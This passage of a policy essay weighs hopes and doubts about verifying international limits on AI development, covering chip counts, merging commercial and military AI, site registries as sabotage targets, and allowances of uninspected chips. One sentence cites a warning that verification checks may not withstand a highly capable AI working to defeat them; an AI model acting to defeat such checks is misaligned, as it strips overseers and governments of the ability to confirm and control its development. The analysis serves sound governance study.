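People who are hopeful about verification can point out that private companies, not governments, lead AI development. Inspectors could count the chips in a commercial data centre without seeing warheads or bomber bases, so civilian ownership should make the transparency-security trade-off milder. Baker and colleagues would reduce the exposure further by exempting smaller computing sites.

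Sceptics answer that the separation between commercial and military AI is already disappearing. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect frontier models to be built into existing military tools. An inspector who learned the weaknesses of a commercial model might know how to mislead the military system built on it. Trade secrets have become military secrets too, since a training method that helps a company write software may also help its government break into foreign networks.

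Even a list of sites could be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage a rival that tried to dominate AI on its own, and a registry would show those states where to strike. Khrushchev objected to Open Skies on similar grounds. The objection applies less to the locations of large data centres, which satellites can find anyway, than to details such as which building trains the best model and which power line supplies it.

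On balance, the hopeful view is convincing for chip counts and checks that a site is idle, because these reveal little that a rival could use. The sceptics have the better argument where auditors would need to read code or observe research. Hickey suggests that AI itself could help analysts tell civilian from military activity by sorting through large amounts of information, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that could withstand a highly capable AI working to defeat them.

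Military and intelligence computers pose a problem for either view. If a training limit exempted them, a government could move its forbidden work there, but if the limit covered them, inspectors would have to enter some of the most secret buildings in each country. The two governments might compromise by letting each keep a small number of uninspected chips. In the calculation above, 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs. If better methods made training four times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equivalent model in about ten weeks, and the allowance would have to shrink.
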